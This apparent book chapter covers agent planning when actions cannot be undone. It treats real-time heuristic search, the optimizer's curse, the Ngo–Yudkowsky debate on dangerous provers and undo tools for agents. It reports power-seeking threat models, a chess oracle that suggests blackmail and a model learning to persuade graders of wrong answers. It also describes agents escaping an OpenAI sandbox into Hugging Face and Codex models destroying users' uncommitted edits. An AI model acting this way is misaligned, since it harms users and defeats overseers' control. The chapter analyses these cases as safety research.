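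Attempts also aren't independent when one changes the conditions for the next. Nau's robot with the broken sensor left the second robot a slightly different world to search. A burglar who sets off an alarm on the first try will find the second harder. But an agent that works out why it failed may do better next time.

A failed attempt may also rule out any further ones. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 12% of the time and that one failure in ten is final. Then the agent's chance of ever succeeding is

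p / (p + (1 − p) × q) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.1) ≈ 58%

where q is the chance that a failure is final. With q at zero, patience would be enough to guarantee success. With q at 0.1, even unlimited patience leaves a 42% chance that the agent never succeeds.

### Acting before the search is finished

*Real-time heuristic search* is a family of planning methods for agents that must choose each action within a fixed time. A *heuristic* is a quick estimate of how far the agent still is from the goal, such as the straight-line distance on a map.

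An offline planner such as A*, a standard method for finding the cheapest route, adds the cost so far to the estimated cost still to come. It explores the states with the lowest total first and delivers a complete plan before the agent moves. A common real-time method, LSS-LRTA*, uses A* in short bursts:

1. Starting from the agent's current state, it explores as many states as the time limit permits.
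2. It picks the most promising state at the edge of the region it has explored.
3. It corrects its cost estimates for the explored region in light of what it found. This keeps the agent from going back and forth forever between states that look good.
4. The agent moves toward the chosen state, and the planner starts again from there.

In a finite space with no dead ends, the agent eventually reaches the goal, although it may have to retrace its steps. *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (Bulitko and Bulitko, 2009) proves upper limits on the total cost for a wide class of methods that let an agent choose to return to an earlier state.

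If there are dead ends, the problem is in the second step of the list. A state at the edge of the explored region can look excellent even when the goal can't be reached from it. For example, a car on a grid that is moving 10 cells per turn and can change its speed by 1 each turn needs at least 9 + 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 45 cells to stop. A planner that searches three turns ahead covers at most 11 + 12 + 13 = 36 cells. If a wall 40 cells away blocks the whole track, it is outside the planner's search, but the car is already too close to avoid it. The heuristic makes this worse because it favors states closer to the goal, which the car reaches by going fast.

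*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-time Heuristic Search* tested LSS-LRTA* in two simulated worlds. One was a racetrack with rules like these. In the other, the agent had to cross a 50-by-50 traffic grid with moving obstacles and a few protected cells, or bunkers. The agent crashed in a large share of the trials. More planning time reduced the number of crashes but didn't eliminate them, even when the method explored 1,000 states per decision.

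### SafeRTS keeps an escape route

The same paper introduces SafeRTS, a planner that tries to move only to states from which it has found a path to safety. It relies on the user to supply a test that marks some states as safe, such as standing in a bunker or being at rest on the racetrack, and an estimate of the distance to the nearest safe state. On the racetrack, this distance is the number of turns the car needs to brake to a stop.

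SafeRTS alternates between searching for the goal and searching for safety. It first explores 10 states in the direction of the goal, then up to 10 more to find a path from the most promising state so far to a safe state. If it finds a path, it has a *safety proof* for the promising state and resumes searching for the goal with the same limit. If it fails, it doubles the limit for the next round. The limit prevents it from spending all its time on a state that may have no path to safety.

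When time runs out, SafeRTS moves the agent along one of the most promising paths, as far as it has proved the path safe. If it has found no safe move, the agent stays where it is and the search continues. If the agent can't stay where it is, the planner fails.

Simpler precautions worked less well. One variant of LSS-LRTA* only recorded safe states it happened to find. It crashed less often than the original but still did not reliably keep the agent safe. Another first checked every possible sequence of moves up to a fixed depth, which was safer but slow, because the agent never moved faster than it could look ahead. SafeRTS was the only real-time method tested that never failed in the experiments. It also reached the goal sooner than the other real-time methods, and in traffic it took only slightly longer than a perfect plan would have.

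The paper proves that SafeRTS always reaches the goal under certain assumptions. The agent must know its exact state and the effect of every action, and there must be finitely many states. The heuristic must never overestimate the remaining cost, and every action must have a cost above some minimum. The agent must start in a safe state, and it must be able to reach the goal from every safe state and stay put in any of them. The proof also uses a stricter rule for choosing moves than the reported experiments did.

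These assumptions require most of the knowledge that, according to the adversary argument, an agent can't have in general. The user has to know in advance where the safe places are and whether the goal is reachable from them. This is easy on the racetrack, since a stationary car can always set off again. In traffic the test is only a rule of thumb, because obstacles might keep an agent in its bunker forever. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the success in traffic, which is an experimental result.

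### Proving safety at the right moment

*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* found that SafeRTS wastes effort by trying to prove states safe too early. If the planner proves a state safe and then explores five steps beyond it, a proof for the farther state would have been more useful, because an agent that can escape from there can also escape from every state along the way. The successor, RTFS, therefore finishes exploring first and spends the rest of its time on safety proofs for the most promising states.

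RTFS searches for proof that a state is safe because one path to safety is enough, whereas proving that a state is a dead end requires ruling out every path. RTFS also records the dead ends it identifies, but this saved only 0.5 to 2.5% of the search and made no statistically significant difference to performance.

The paper tests the planners in a simulated flight called Airspace, where the aircraft's speed equals its altitude. Altitudes 0 and 1 are free of obstacles, and above them every cell has a 5% chance of containing one. Measurements at 100,000 states per altitude show that the search for safety gets harder as the aircraft speeds up.

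| Altitude and speed | Share of states with an escape route | Average steps to safety | States explored to find the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 70% | 14 | 18 |
| 15 | 35% | 25 | 45 |
| 19 | 6% | 32 | 68 |

Every planner in this study avoided every dead end, so the comparison was about speed. In Airspace, RTFS flew faster than SafeRTS. In traffic, neither was consistently better. On the racetrack, RTFS drove faster on average, but SafeRTS reached the goal sooner when planning time was short or moderate. The researchers saw this as a sign that the racetrack is a poor test, because a single early choice between two routes can decide the result.

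RTFS also has an adjustable split between searching for the goal and searching for safety. In a version of Airspace with fewer obstacles, the aircraft flew faster when the planner spent 90% of its effort on safety instead of 50%. The planner allows high speeds only when it has found an escape route, and at high speed those routes are long and hard to find. Together with a slightly greedier search for the goal, the extra safety effort doubled the average speed, though the best split depends on the environment.

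All of these results come from simulations in which the planner's model was exact. A safety proof is a path in the model, so it does not guarantee safety if the real brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

### Waiting can be irreversible

SafeRTS falls back on staying put, which works only in some environments. Cserna (2019), in *Real-Time Planning for Robots*, points out that a fixed-wing aircraft can't pause while its planner thinks. An agent on the ground can stand still, but the world around it may go on changing. In the traffic simulation, A* would find an excellent route around the obstacles' starting positions, but they would have moved by the time it finished. Similarly, someone who thinks over a job offer until the deadline has passed loses it just as surely as if they had turned it down.

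Waiting can also be the cautious choice. Boyar and colleagues consider a problem that amounts to placing as few inspectors as possible at road junctions so that every road has one at an end. The planner sees the map piece by piece. If it must decide about each junction at once, the worst-case ratio of inspectors placed to inspectors needed is n − 1 for n junctions. If it can postpone placements without penalty, the ratio falls to 2, even though every placement is still permanent. Delay helps here because the junctions stay available while the planner learns more of the map.

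Delay is at least somewhat bad for most agents, and Cserna measures it by *goal achievement time*, the time between receiving a goal and reaching it. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans for 2 seconds and drives for 10 is done in 12 seconds. If it plans for 10 seconds to find a route that takes 5, it needs 15. Cserna also developed a planner that considers the value of thinking time when it picks a move, so it sometimes passes over the move that looks best for one that gives it longer to plan what comes next.

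## Does success at proof search show that a system could plan in the world?

An agent that gets only one chance to act can still search as freely as a prover if it first searches in a world model, where it can discard a thousand plans before carrying one out. A prover's model is exact, so a line that works in Lean also works in the finished proof. But because a world model is approximate, a plan that works in it can fail in the world, and the agent may find this out only after acting.

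A system can become an excellent prover without ever predicting what an action would do to anything outside the proof, so success at proof search is weak evidence that it could plan in the world. It is also weak evidence that the system could not. People who disagree about the dangers of AI have drawn opposite lessons from theorem provers.

### Go and chess as a middle case

A move in Go or chess is final, like many actions in the world, but the rules are known exactly, as in Lean. A program can therefore examine millions of lines of play before it moves.

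The program can list every move its opponent could make, but it can't predict with certainty which one the opponent will choose. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250. Looking three moves ahead for each side means considering about 1.8 billion lines (35⁶) in chess and about 244 trillion (250⁶) in Go. A program can't search to the end of most games, so it stops at some depth and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

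The rules are exact, so errors come from the estimates. Suppose a simple chess program counts a queen as 9 points and a pawn as 1, and its search stops just after its queen takes a pawn. It scores the line as a gain of 1 point. If the opponent can then take the queen, the line loses 8. Programmers call this error the *horizon effect*. Searching one move deeper exposes it, because the program can compute exactly what the extra move does.

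In the physical world, looking further ahead can make a forecast less reliable. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a 10-step sequence right 90% of the time, a 100-step sequence 37% of the time and a 500-step sequence less than 1% of the time. An agent can limit this buildup of errors by observing the result of each step and replanning, as long as it can recover from its early mistakes.

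Chess programs also plan again after every move, partly because a complete plan would be too long to write down. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post about the dangers of powerful plans, one reader applies this point to biology as well, where a full plan for a series of experiments would have to cover every possible result and how to revise one's theories in response. In chess, a book with an answer to each of 35 possible replies would need about 2.8 quadrillion entries for the tenth reply alone. Another commenter notes that half a page of moves would let a beginner beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, if whoever wrote them could predict all of Carlsen's replies.

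Game programs can also practice without risk. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself, and each loss used up only computing time. Its success shows that search can work even when moves can't be undone, if the rules are exact and failures in practice do no harm. An agent in the physical world may have neither exact rules nor a harmless way to practice.

### The best-looking of 1,000 worthless plans

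Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans, all worth 0. Its model scores each plan with a random error that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between −1 and 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, which is about 3.2 on average, even though the plan is worth 0.

A planner that picks the plan its model rates highest is more likely to pick one the model has overrated, even if the model doesn't overrate plans in general. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. More search makes the overestimate larger, because it gives the planner more plans that the model might have overrated.

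In practice, some plans are better than others, so search produces a real gain as well as an illusory one. In the last two columns of the table, the plans' true values are also assumed to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and both values and errors are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Plans compared | Top score if all plans are worth 0 | Top score if plans differ in value | Average true value of that top plan |
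|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

In this example, half of the top plan's score is real. In general, the real share is

V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values (the square of their standard deviation) and E is the variance of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the real share drops to a tenth.

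An agent that knows how large its errors tend to be can correct for the curse by multiplying each score by this share. The correction can change which plan it should pick. Suppose a familiar kind of plan scores 2 with an error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar kind scores 4 with an error of 2. The corrected scores are 1.6 and 0.8, so the familiar plan is better. The correction is difficult to make because the agent has to know how wrong its model is about plans unlike any it has tried.

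The errors described so far lead at worst to disappointment, but a rarer kind could be more harmful. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 would be a disaster, but a flaw in the model gives it the highest score. An agent that considers 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99%. The agent chooses such a plan whenever it finds one, so a more thorough search is more dangerous here. This result doesn't follow from the optimizer's curse alone, because it also requires the model to give some disastrous plans excellent scores.

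Provers also use noisy estimates, and they waste time on states that look better than they are, but a proof checker, not the estimate, decides whether a proof is correct. Suppose a prover has 1,000 candidate proofs and the only correct one is ranked 400th. If it checks them in that order at 0.2 seconds each, it will reject the first 399 and find the correct proof in 80 seconds. An agent with 1,000 business plans and no equivalent of the checker would launch the one it ranked first.

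This protection depends on the checker being sound. A search large enough to find a rare flaw in a world model might also find a rare bug in a checker, so checking the Riemann proof with several independent programs was a sensible precaution.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on theorem provers

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a powerful theorem prover would be dangerous. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is extremely difficult to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, a problem called *alignment*. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic.

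Ngo expected that a system trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without acquiring goals about the world. He thought mathematics was closer to pattern recognition than running a company is, since a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and consistency over long periods. He also cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do various reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

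Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much different skills have in common. Humans didn't evolve to prove theorems. They do mathematics with abilities that helped their ancestors make stone tools and deal with each other, so a system that learned to prove theorems in a similarly general way might also be able to make tools and manipulate people. He compared this to an AI trained to drive only red cars, which would already have the skill to drive a blue one.

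The evolutionary argument shows only that general reasoning about the world is one way to do mathematics. Evolution never selected people for theorem proving, so any human who proves theorems must be using abilities that evolved for something else. This would be true even if a specialized system could do the same work in a completely different way.

Yudkowsky thought a system might be able to prove a result such as the abc conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, by combining a vast number of memorized patterns with a deep search, without needing to understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He didn't claim that every prover would be dangerous, and he expected training on theorems to produce dangerous general abilities more slowly than training on most other tasks.

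He saw a larger gap between mathematics and science. A computer can check a proof, but people may have to judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments to distinguish between them, which means predicting what would happen under each hypothesis. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analyzed data it hadn't helped collect might be more dangerous than a prover but less dangerous than an active experimenter.

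General-purpose language models are now among the strongest provers, but they are a poor test of either view because they also learn from text about people, companies and machines. If a model can both prove a theorem and plan a software project, its planning ability may have come from any part of its training.

### Does the danger lie in the search?

Yudkowsky argued that a system that only wrote plans could be almost as dangerous as one that carried them out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* develops a similar argument through a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. The example is a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, which are useful for almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring them would harm people, because a plan can cure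 cancer without respecting everything else people value.

All of this would be true of the list before anyone chose a plan. In this view, the danger comes from how hard it is to find a plan that is both effective and safe, and who carries it out matters little. An *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, would face the same problem as an agent. People could read its plans before acting on them, but they would have to recognize the harmful ones and might have to reject a great many.

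The argument assumes that the search ranks plans only by whether they would cure cancer. A search that also accounted for harm would produce a different list, but only if its designers could describe harm well enough. In a later conversation, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a plan would still be dangerous if the system that produced it had good aims. Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute answered that a powerful planner with the right aims would solve most of the problem, and that giving it those aims was the hard part. A difficult search is therefore dangerous only if it has the wrong target and nobody can detect the harm in the plans it finds.

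Yudkowsky doubted that human review would help much. He asked why people hadn't already thought of a plan if it was simple enough for them to understand fully. Mathematical proofs are a counterexample, since they can take days to find and seconds to check. But people can't check a plan for acting in the world this way, because its success depends on facts that aren't in the plan, and the only complete test is to carry it out.

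Ngo replied to the cancer argument by keeping its wording but replacing "cure cancer" with winning a chess game against a grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and, finally, taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo guessed that it would also fail for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to accept it for the galaxy, but wanted to know why curing cancer belonged with the dangerous tasks.

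The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 bears out his guess. Alpöge and Claude solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics without taking over anything, so difficulty alone doesn't make a search dangerous. But Claude is a general-purpose model, so we can't infer from the result whether a system that can't plan in the world could have done the same.

One commenter on the post suggests that safety depends on both how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company are both hard, but the proof is isolated, while the company involves the world at every step. Another commenter imagines an oracle that knows about people and looks for the surest way to win a chess game. It advises the player to hint at an affair by asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, so that the grandmaster loses on purpose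 to keep the affair secret.

An ordinary chess program couldn't find this plan, however deeply it searched, because its model contains a board and pieces but no grandmaster. A prover that works only with Lean's proof states is also limited to what its model covers. A language model that proves theorems doesn't have this limit because it was trained on a great deal of text about people, so its safety has to come from its aims or from restrictions on what it can do.

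### Proving a theorem doesn't steer the world

Another participant in these discussions asked Yudkowsky why a prover couldn't help with alignment. If researchers could state part of the problem as a theorem, a prover could work on it without any information about people or the universe, and finding the proof wouldn't involve steering events in the world.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that nobody could state the right theorem, and he considered the danger of the proof search minor by comparison. His example was an AI that has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. Anyone who could state as a theorem that the AI would do this, he said, would already have done more than enough work to align it.

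Part of the difficulty is that the theorem would need a description of the world. It is easy to define a function that picks the best action from a correct list of actions and their values, but making the list is hard because it requires predicting each action's result and judging how good it would be. Lean gives a prover an exact account of what each tactic does, but there is no such account of strawberries, laboratories and people.

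A proof can still affect the world once someone uses it, for example to break a code. Yudkowsky stressed that every output of an AI has effects, but so does every output of a program that plays Pac-Man, and even its best moves are harmless. For this question, effects matter only if the system chose its output because of them. A prover chooses a tactic for its chance of leading to a complete proof, regardless of what a reader might later do with the proof.

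The same reasoning applies to training, which favors abilities that increase reward. Ngo argued that systems trained to answer questions, with little contact with the physical world, would lack many of the traits needed to pursue goals there. He suggested asking how much extra reward an AI that does engineering would get from learning to model people, compared with getting better at engineering.

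A prover rewarded only when Lean accepts its proofs gains nothing from modeling people, because persuasion has no effect on Lean's checks. Modeling people can help if people grade the work. Suppose a system gets 60% of its answers right, and its graders accept all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, which is 62% of its answers overall. If the system learns to make wrong answers persuasive, so that graders accept 30% of them, the total rises to 72%. Training would then reward an ability to influence people, even though the subject was still mathematics.

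Yudkowsky pointed out that selection can also produce abilities it never rewarded. For example, selection for toolmaking and social scheming produced human brains that could eventually build nuclear power plants. This is a good reason not to assume that a system lacks an ability just because nobody trained it for that. But human ancestors were already acting in the physical world and dealing with other people. Their history shows that one kind of planning in the world can lead to another, which is a smaller step than going from proof search to planning in the world.

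### Two inferences from the same fact

A prover can try a step to see what it does, but an agent in the world often can't.

An agent can't learn what an irreversible action does by trying it and then undoing it, so it needs to predict the consequences to choose well. Capable agents in the world should therefore be able to reason about consequences. The more irreversible actions they take, and the more important those actions are, the more they need this ability.

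A prover doesn't need to predict anything about the world, so success at proof search is weak evidence that a system can. Suppose a new system has an estimated 50% chance of being able to reason about real-world consequences. Suppose also that 90% of systems with this ability would do well at proof search, but so would 70% of those without it. If the system does well, the estimate should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. If just 10% of systems without the ability would do well, the estimate should rise to 90%.

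The first conclusion counts against the hope that AI systems will become highly capable in the world without learning to reason about consequences. The second counts against treating the harmlessness of provers as evidence that other AI systems will be harmless, but also against treating every powerful search as a step toward a system that plans to take over. We can't infer what an agent will want from either conclusion, because an agent can predict that an action would hurt someone and avoid it for that reason.

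The first inference also has exceptions, because the agent doesn't always have to do the predicting. *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. *Selection* compares explicit options, and only the final output matters, which is a fair description of proof search. The example of *control* is a heat-seeking missile, which has only one flight but doesn't need to compare thousands of possible flights. It can keep correcting its course toward the heat because its designers worked out in advance how it should respond.

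Animals can also rely on the results of earlier attempts. Yudkowsky described how, when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small changes in many parts of its brain make it more likely to succeed next time. The cat can't undo a pounce, but it can draw on its own earlier attempts and those of its ancestors, and it may be using learned patterns with little or no search.

### When work allows many trials

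If irreversible actions create the need for prediction, work that allows many trials should require less of it. Software companies provide a good test, since they can show a new design to some of their users and compare the results. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on such experiments, describes a case from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In 2012, an employee suggested making the headlines of ads longer by adding the first line of the text below them. The idea was one of hundreds and was given low priority, so nobody worked on it for more than six months. Then a developer tried it because it was easy to program, and it raised revenue more than any other idea in Bing's history.

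A cheap trial revealed a result that nobody had predicted, much as a prover can succeed with a tactic that its model rated as unlikely. A company that could launch only one of the hundreds of ideas, without testing any first, would almost certainly have chosen a different one.

A trial of this kind isn't quite a reset, though. A prover can return to exactly the same proof state and try a different tactic, but *Hunt data* explains that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to groups that are similar on average, and compare the groups.

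The comparison is noisy, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. If a company tests 10 equally good designs, the best result will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. A common remedy is to test the winner again in a new trial. The luck that put it first doesn't carry over, so the second result is a fair estimate. Scoring a plan again with the same flawed world model wouldn't remove the bias, because the same flaw would affect the new score.

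The second trial checks the result, as a proof checker would, but it can't settle the question with certainty. It also measures only what happens while it runs. A design that raises revenue for two weeks might drive users away over two years.

Laboratory scientists can repeat their experiments too, but they still need to predict. A chemist with six conditions to adjust and 10 settings for each has a million possible combinations. Trying them all at one experiment an hour would take 114 years, so the chemist has to guess which experiments are worth doing, even if every one of them is safe. Provers also have to guess, but about proof states rather than the world.

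How much prediction a task requires therefore depends on how many trials are possible and how much time and resources each one takes, as well as on whether actions are final. One of the commenters on the dangers of plans concedes that curing cancer might require only an enormous amount of fast trial and error, in which case it wouldn't need the long-range planning that worries them. Some final actions also become routine through practice on other cases. A surgeon can't take back an incision, but surgeons have learned from many earlier operations. The first inference is strongest for actions that are both final and unlike anything the agent, its designers or its predecessors have tried before.

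The second inference extends beyond mathematics. A coding agent that can run its tests any number of times in a copy of the software works under conditions much like a prover's. Its success is only modest evidence that it could change a live system correctly the first time. Success in experimental science is better evidence of an ability to plan in the world, since a scientist has to form hypotheses about the world and choose informative trials. But a high success rate in science may also be due in large part to repetition. For an action that the system could take only once, the relevant figure is its success rate on a single attempt.

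## How far can agents in the world be given an undo?

Engineers can make it possible to undo many of an agent's actions that would otherwise be final. For example, a company can copy its database before an agent reorganizes the records, then restore the copy if the result is bad. This works well for data on computers the company controls. It works less well once customers or other companies have reacted to the agent's actions, and hardly at all for broken objects or injured people.

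### What each kind of undo restores

Engineers rely mainly on five methods. The last two in the table prevent mistakes, so they can't help once the agent has acted.

| Method | What it restores or protects | What it leaves changed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot (a saved copy of a system) | The system, exactly as it was | Everything outside the system; good work done since the save is lost |
| Sandbox (an isolated environment) | Everything inside, since a developer can delete it and start again | Anything that has left the sandbox |
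| Compensating action, such as a refund | An acceptable state | Fees, delays and whatever people have learned |
| Delayed commitment | Everything, until the deadline | The time spent waiting, and everything after the deadline |
| Human confirmation | Nothing, but it can stop an action | The effects of any action a person approves by mistake |

Going back to a snapshot is called a *rollback*. Suppose a shop takes a snapshot of its database at 9:00, an agent corrupts the price list at 9:40, and the staff notice at 11:00. A rollback repairs the prices but also erases every order placed since 9:00, although the customers still have their confirmation emails and their cards have still been charged. The staff could restore only the price list, but they would have to deal with 80 minutes of orders placed at the wrong prices. Either way, the later they notice the error, the more orders are affected.

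A sandbox avoids this problem by keeping customers out. OpenAI runs the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, in a container with no network access by default. On a user's own computer, according to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the default sandbox also blocks the network and lets the agent edit files only in the current project. That protects the rest of the computer, but the agent can still damage the project folder, which may hold weeks of the user's work.

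An isolated agent also needs a stand-in for whatever it can't reach. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI wanted to replay its employees' coding sessions with the new model. Replaying them for real would have changed outside systems a second time, so the company restored the code to its state at the time of each session and had another model imitate the outside tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

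A sandbox protects only while its boundary holds. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company responded with stricter isolation and with monitoring that alerts people who can stop a run.

Compensation is an old idea in database research, where a *saga* is a long transaction whose steps each have a remedy. If a travel program books a flight and a hotel and then can't find a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveler is free to make other plans but may have paid two cancellation fees, and someone else may have taken the last seat on the flight.

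Delayed commitment is the easiest method when waiting does no harm. An email program that holds each message for 30 seconds lets the sender fully undo it during that time. An agent can similarly draft all its messages and payments first and send them at the end, when it has had the most time to find its mistakes. Delay is riskier for actions such as buying a ticket, which may sell out while the agent waits.

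### When the instructions change halfway

The right method depends on how reversible the action is. Zhai and colleagues call the four degrees of reversibility from the first section *idempotent* (querying a database), *reversible* (switching on a setting that the agent can switch off again), *compensable* (booking a ticket) and *irreversible* (settling a payment).

The name *idempotent* is slightly misleading. In mathematics, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Erasing a disk fits that definition, so safety depends on the stronger condition that the action changes nothing.

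Zhai and colleagues use the classes to handle a user who changes the instructions while an agent is working. Their program, the Revision Absorber, has three steps:

1. It goes through the agent's past actions in order and finds the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instructions.
2. It reverses or compensates for that action and the later ones, as far as it can.
3. It cuts the agent's context back to the point just before the conflict and plans the rest of the task again.

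In one test, an agent was organizing an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The Absorber kept eight earlier steps, compensated for one and made a new plan. A method that discarded all nine steps and started over ran out of its allowance before finishing.

The table shows averages from 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3. Another model graded the results from 1 to 5. All the tools were simulated, so the runs did not test whether a real caterer would accept a cancellation.

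| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Finished steps thrown away | Undo actions | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 27.6 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 30.2 |
| Know them from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |

The Absorber matched a full restart on quality, within the margin of error, and threw away about one-fifteenth as much work. It reduced total effort by much less, taking 27.6 steps against 30.2, and used about 17% more tokens. Its clearer advantage is that it needs fewer undo actions, each of which might mean an awkward email or a cancellation fee in real use. Even so, it can undo more than necessary, because the second step also cancels later bookings that the new instructions would have allowed.

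Neither method came close to matching an agent that knew the final instructions from the start. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a conflicting compensable action, no algorithm can avoid the cost of the remedy. They conclude that only better tools can reduce these costs, for example by adding a way to cancel or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a process. That is true once the agent has acted, but before then a better planner can also help by putting off actions it can't undo.

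### Tree search on websites

In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) built a web agent that does this. It searches a website's pages much as a prover searches proof states, but a website is only partly reversible. Scrolling or opening a menu changes *temporary state*, which the agent can restore. Submitting a form or deleting an item changes *persistent state*, such as data on the site's server. They call actions that change persistent state *destructive*, even when the user wants the change.

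WebOperator repeats five steps:

1. **Suggest actions.** It asks a language model for several possible next actions, varying the background information so that the suggestions differ. It drops those that can't work, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates.
2. **Score them.** The model estimates how much each action would help. The best go onto a short list of untried actions, which may belong to different pages.
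3. **Choose one by reward and safety.** The agent prefers safe actions early on and puts off destructive ones until there is a good reason to take them. It recalculates these priorities at every step.
4. **Go back if necessary.** If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, the agent opens a second browser tab at the nearest page it can reach directly by its address. It then repeats the remaining steps, such as filling in a form. Before each one, it compares the page with the snapshot it saved on its first visit. If anything differs, it gives up the attempt and the original tab stays as it was.
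5. **Act and check for lasting changes.** The agent takes the action and watches the browser's network traffic. A request that only fetches data is usually harmless, while one that submits or deletes data usually changes the server. After a change of that kind, the agent marks every earlier state as invalid and continues its search from the current page.

Suppose an agent has to order the cheapest kettle in a shop. It can open ten product pages and return to any of them, and it doesn't click "Place order" until it has compared them. After that click, it stops using its saved pages because they show the shop as it was before the order.

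The fifth step is not an undo, so an agent that has ordered the wrong kettle has to look for a way to cancel the order from its current state, and it may already be in a dead end.

The agent also has to guess which actions are destructive before it takes them. It flags most buttons and the Enter key, but not buttons with labels like "search" or "back". Only about 37% of the actions it flagged made a lasting change. These false alarms make the agent somewhat less efficient, but a missed warning could do damage. The agent treats links as safe, but on some sites a link can log the user out or cancel a subscription. The network check would catch some of these mistakes, but only after the agent had acted.

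Dihan and colleagues tested WebOperator on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. With GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, it completed 54.6% of the tasks, compared with 37.2% for the best earlier tree-search agent using the same model. Its success rate rose with the step limit, from 24.4% at 5 steps to 42.7% at 10 and 54.6% at 20. The agent backtracked at least once in about 40% of its successful runs.

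They also added the parts one at a time on a smaller set of 155 tasks, so each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Version of the agent | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion at a time | 47.7% | 74 |
| Drops actions that can't work | 53.5% | 83 |
| Several varied suggestions | 54.8% | 85 |
| Ordinary tree search | 51.6% | 80 |
| Checkpoints and handling of destructive actions | 51.6% | 80 |
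| Choice by reward, safety and context | 58.7% | 91 |
| Checks each page before replaying a step | 60.0% | 93 |

In this test, deciding well when to act helped more than being able to go back more reliably. With ordinary tree search, which assumes that the agent can always go back, the agent completed five fewer tasks than it did without tree search. The rule for choosing actions then added 11 tasks, while checked replay added only two, which could easily be chance.

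Checked replay also has limits that may not show up on the test sites. On a site whose content changes constantly, the pages might never match their snapshots, so the agent could only move forward. The second tab connects to the same server, and usually the same account, so closing it doesn't reverse anything a replayed click has changed on the server.

### How coding agents treat other people's work

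Programmers have better tools for undoing mistakes than most people. Version control systems such as Git keep every version of a file that someone has *committed*, or deliberately saved to the project's history. They don't keep uncommitted edits, so an agent asked to "clean the folder" might run a command that deletes those edits for good.

OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the agent was working. It began training the models with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded them for leaving those edits alone. It also created a test, scored up to 1, of how well a model preserves a user's changes.

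| Model | Score | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 in July) | April and July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 |
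| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 |

GPT-5-Codex fell 0.34 short of a perfect score, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell 0.12 short. Training was only part of the cause, because the product also gave the model extra instructions to ask the user about conflicting edits, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI dropped the extra cautious instructions for GPT-5.6, which may explain part of the decline in July. When the test also required the model to finish its task correctly, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored only 0.44.

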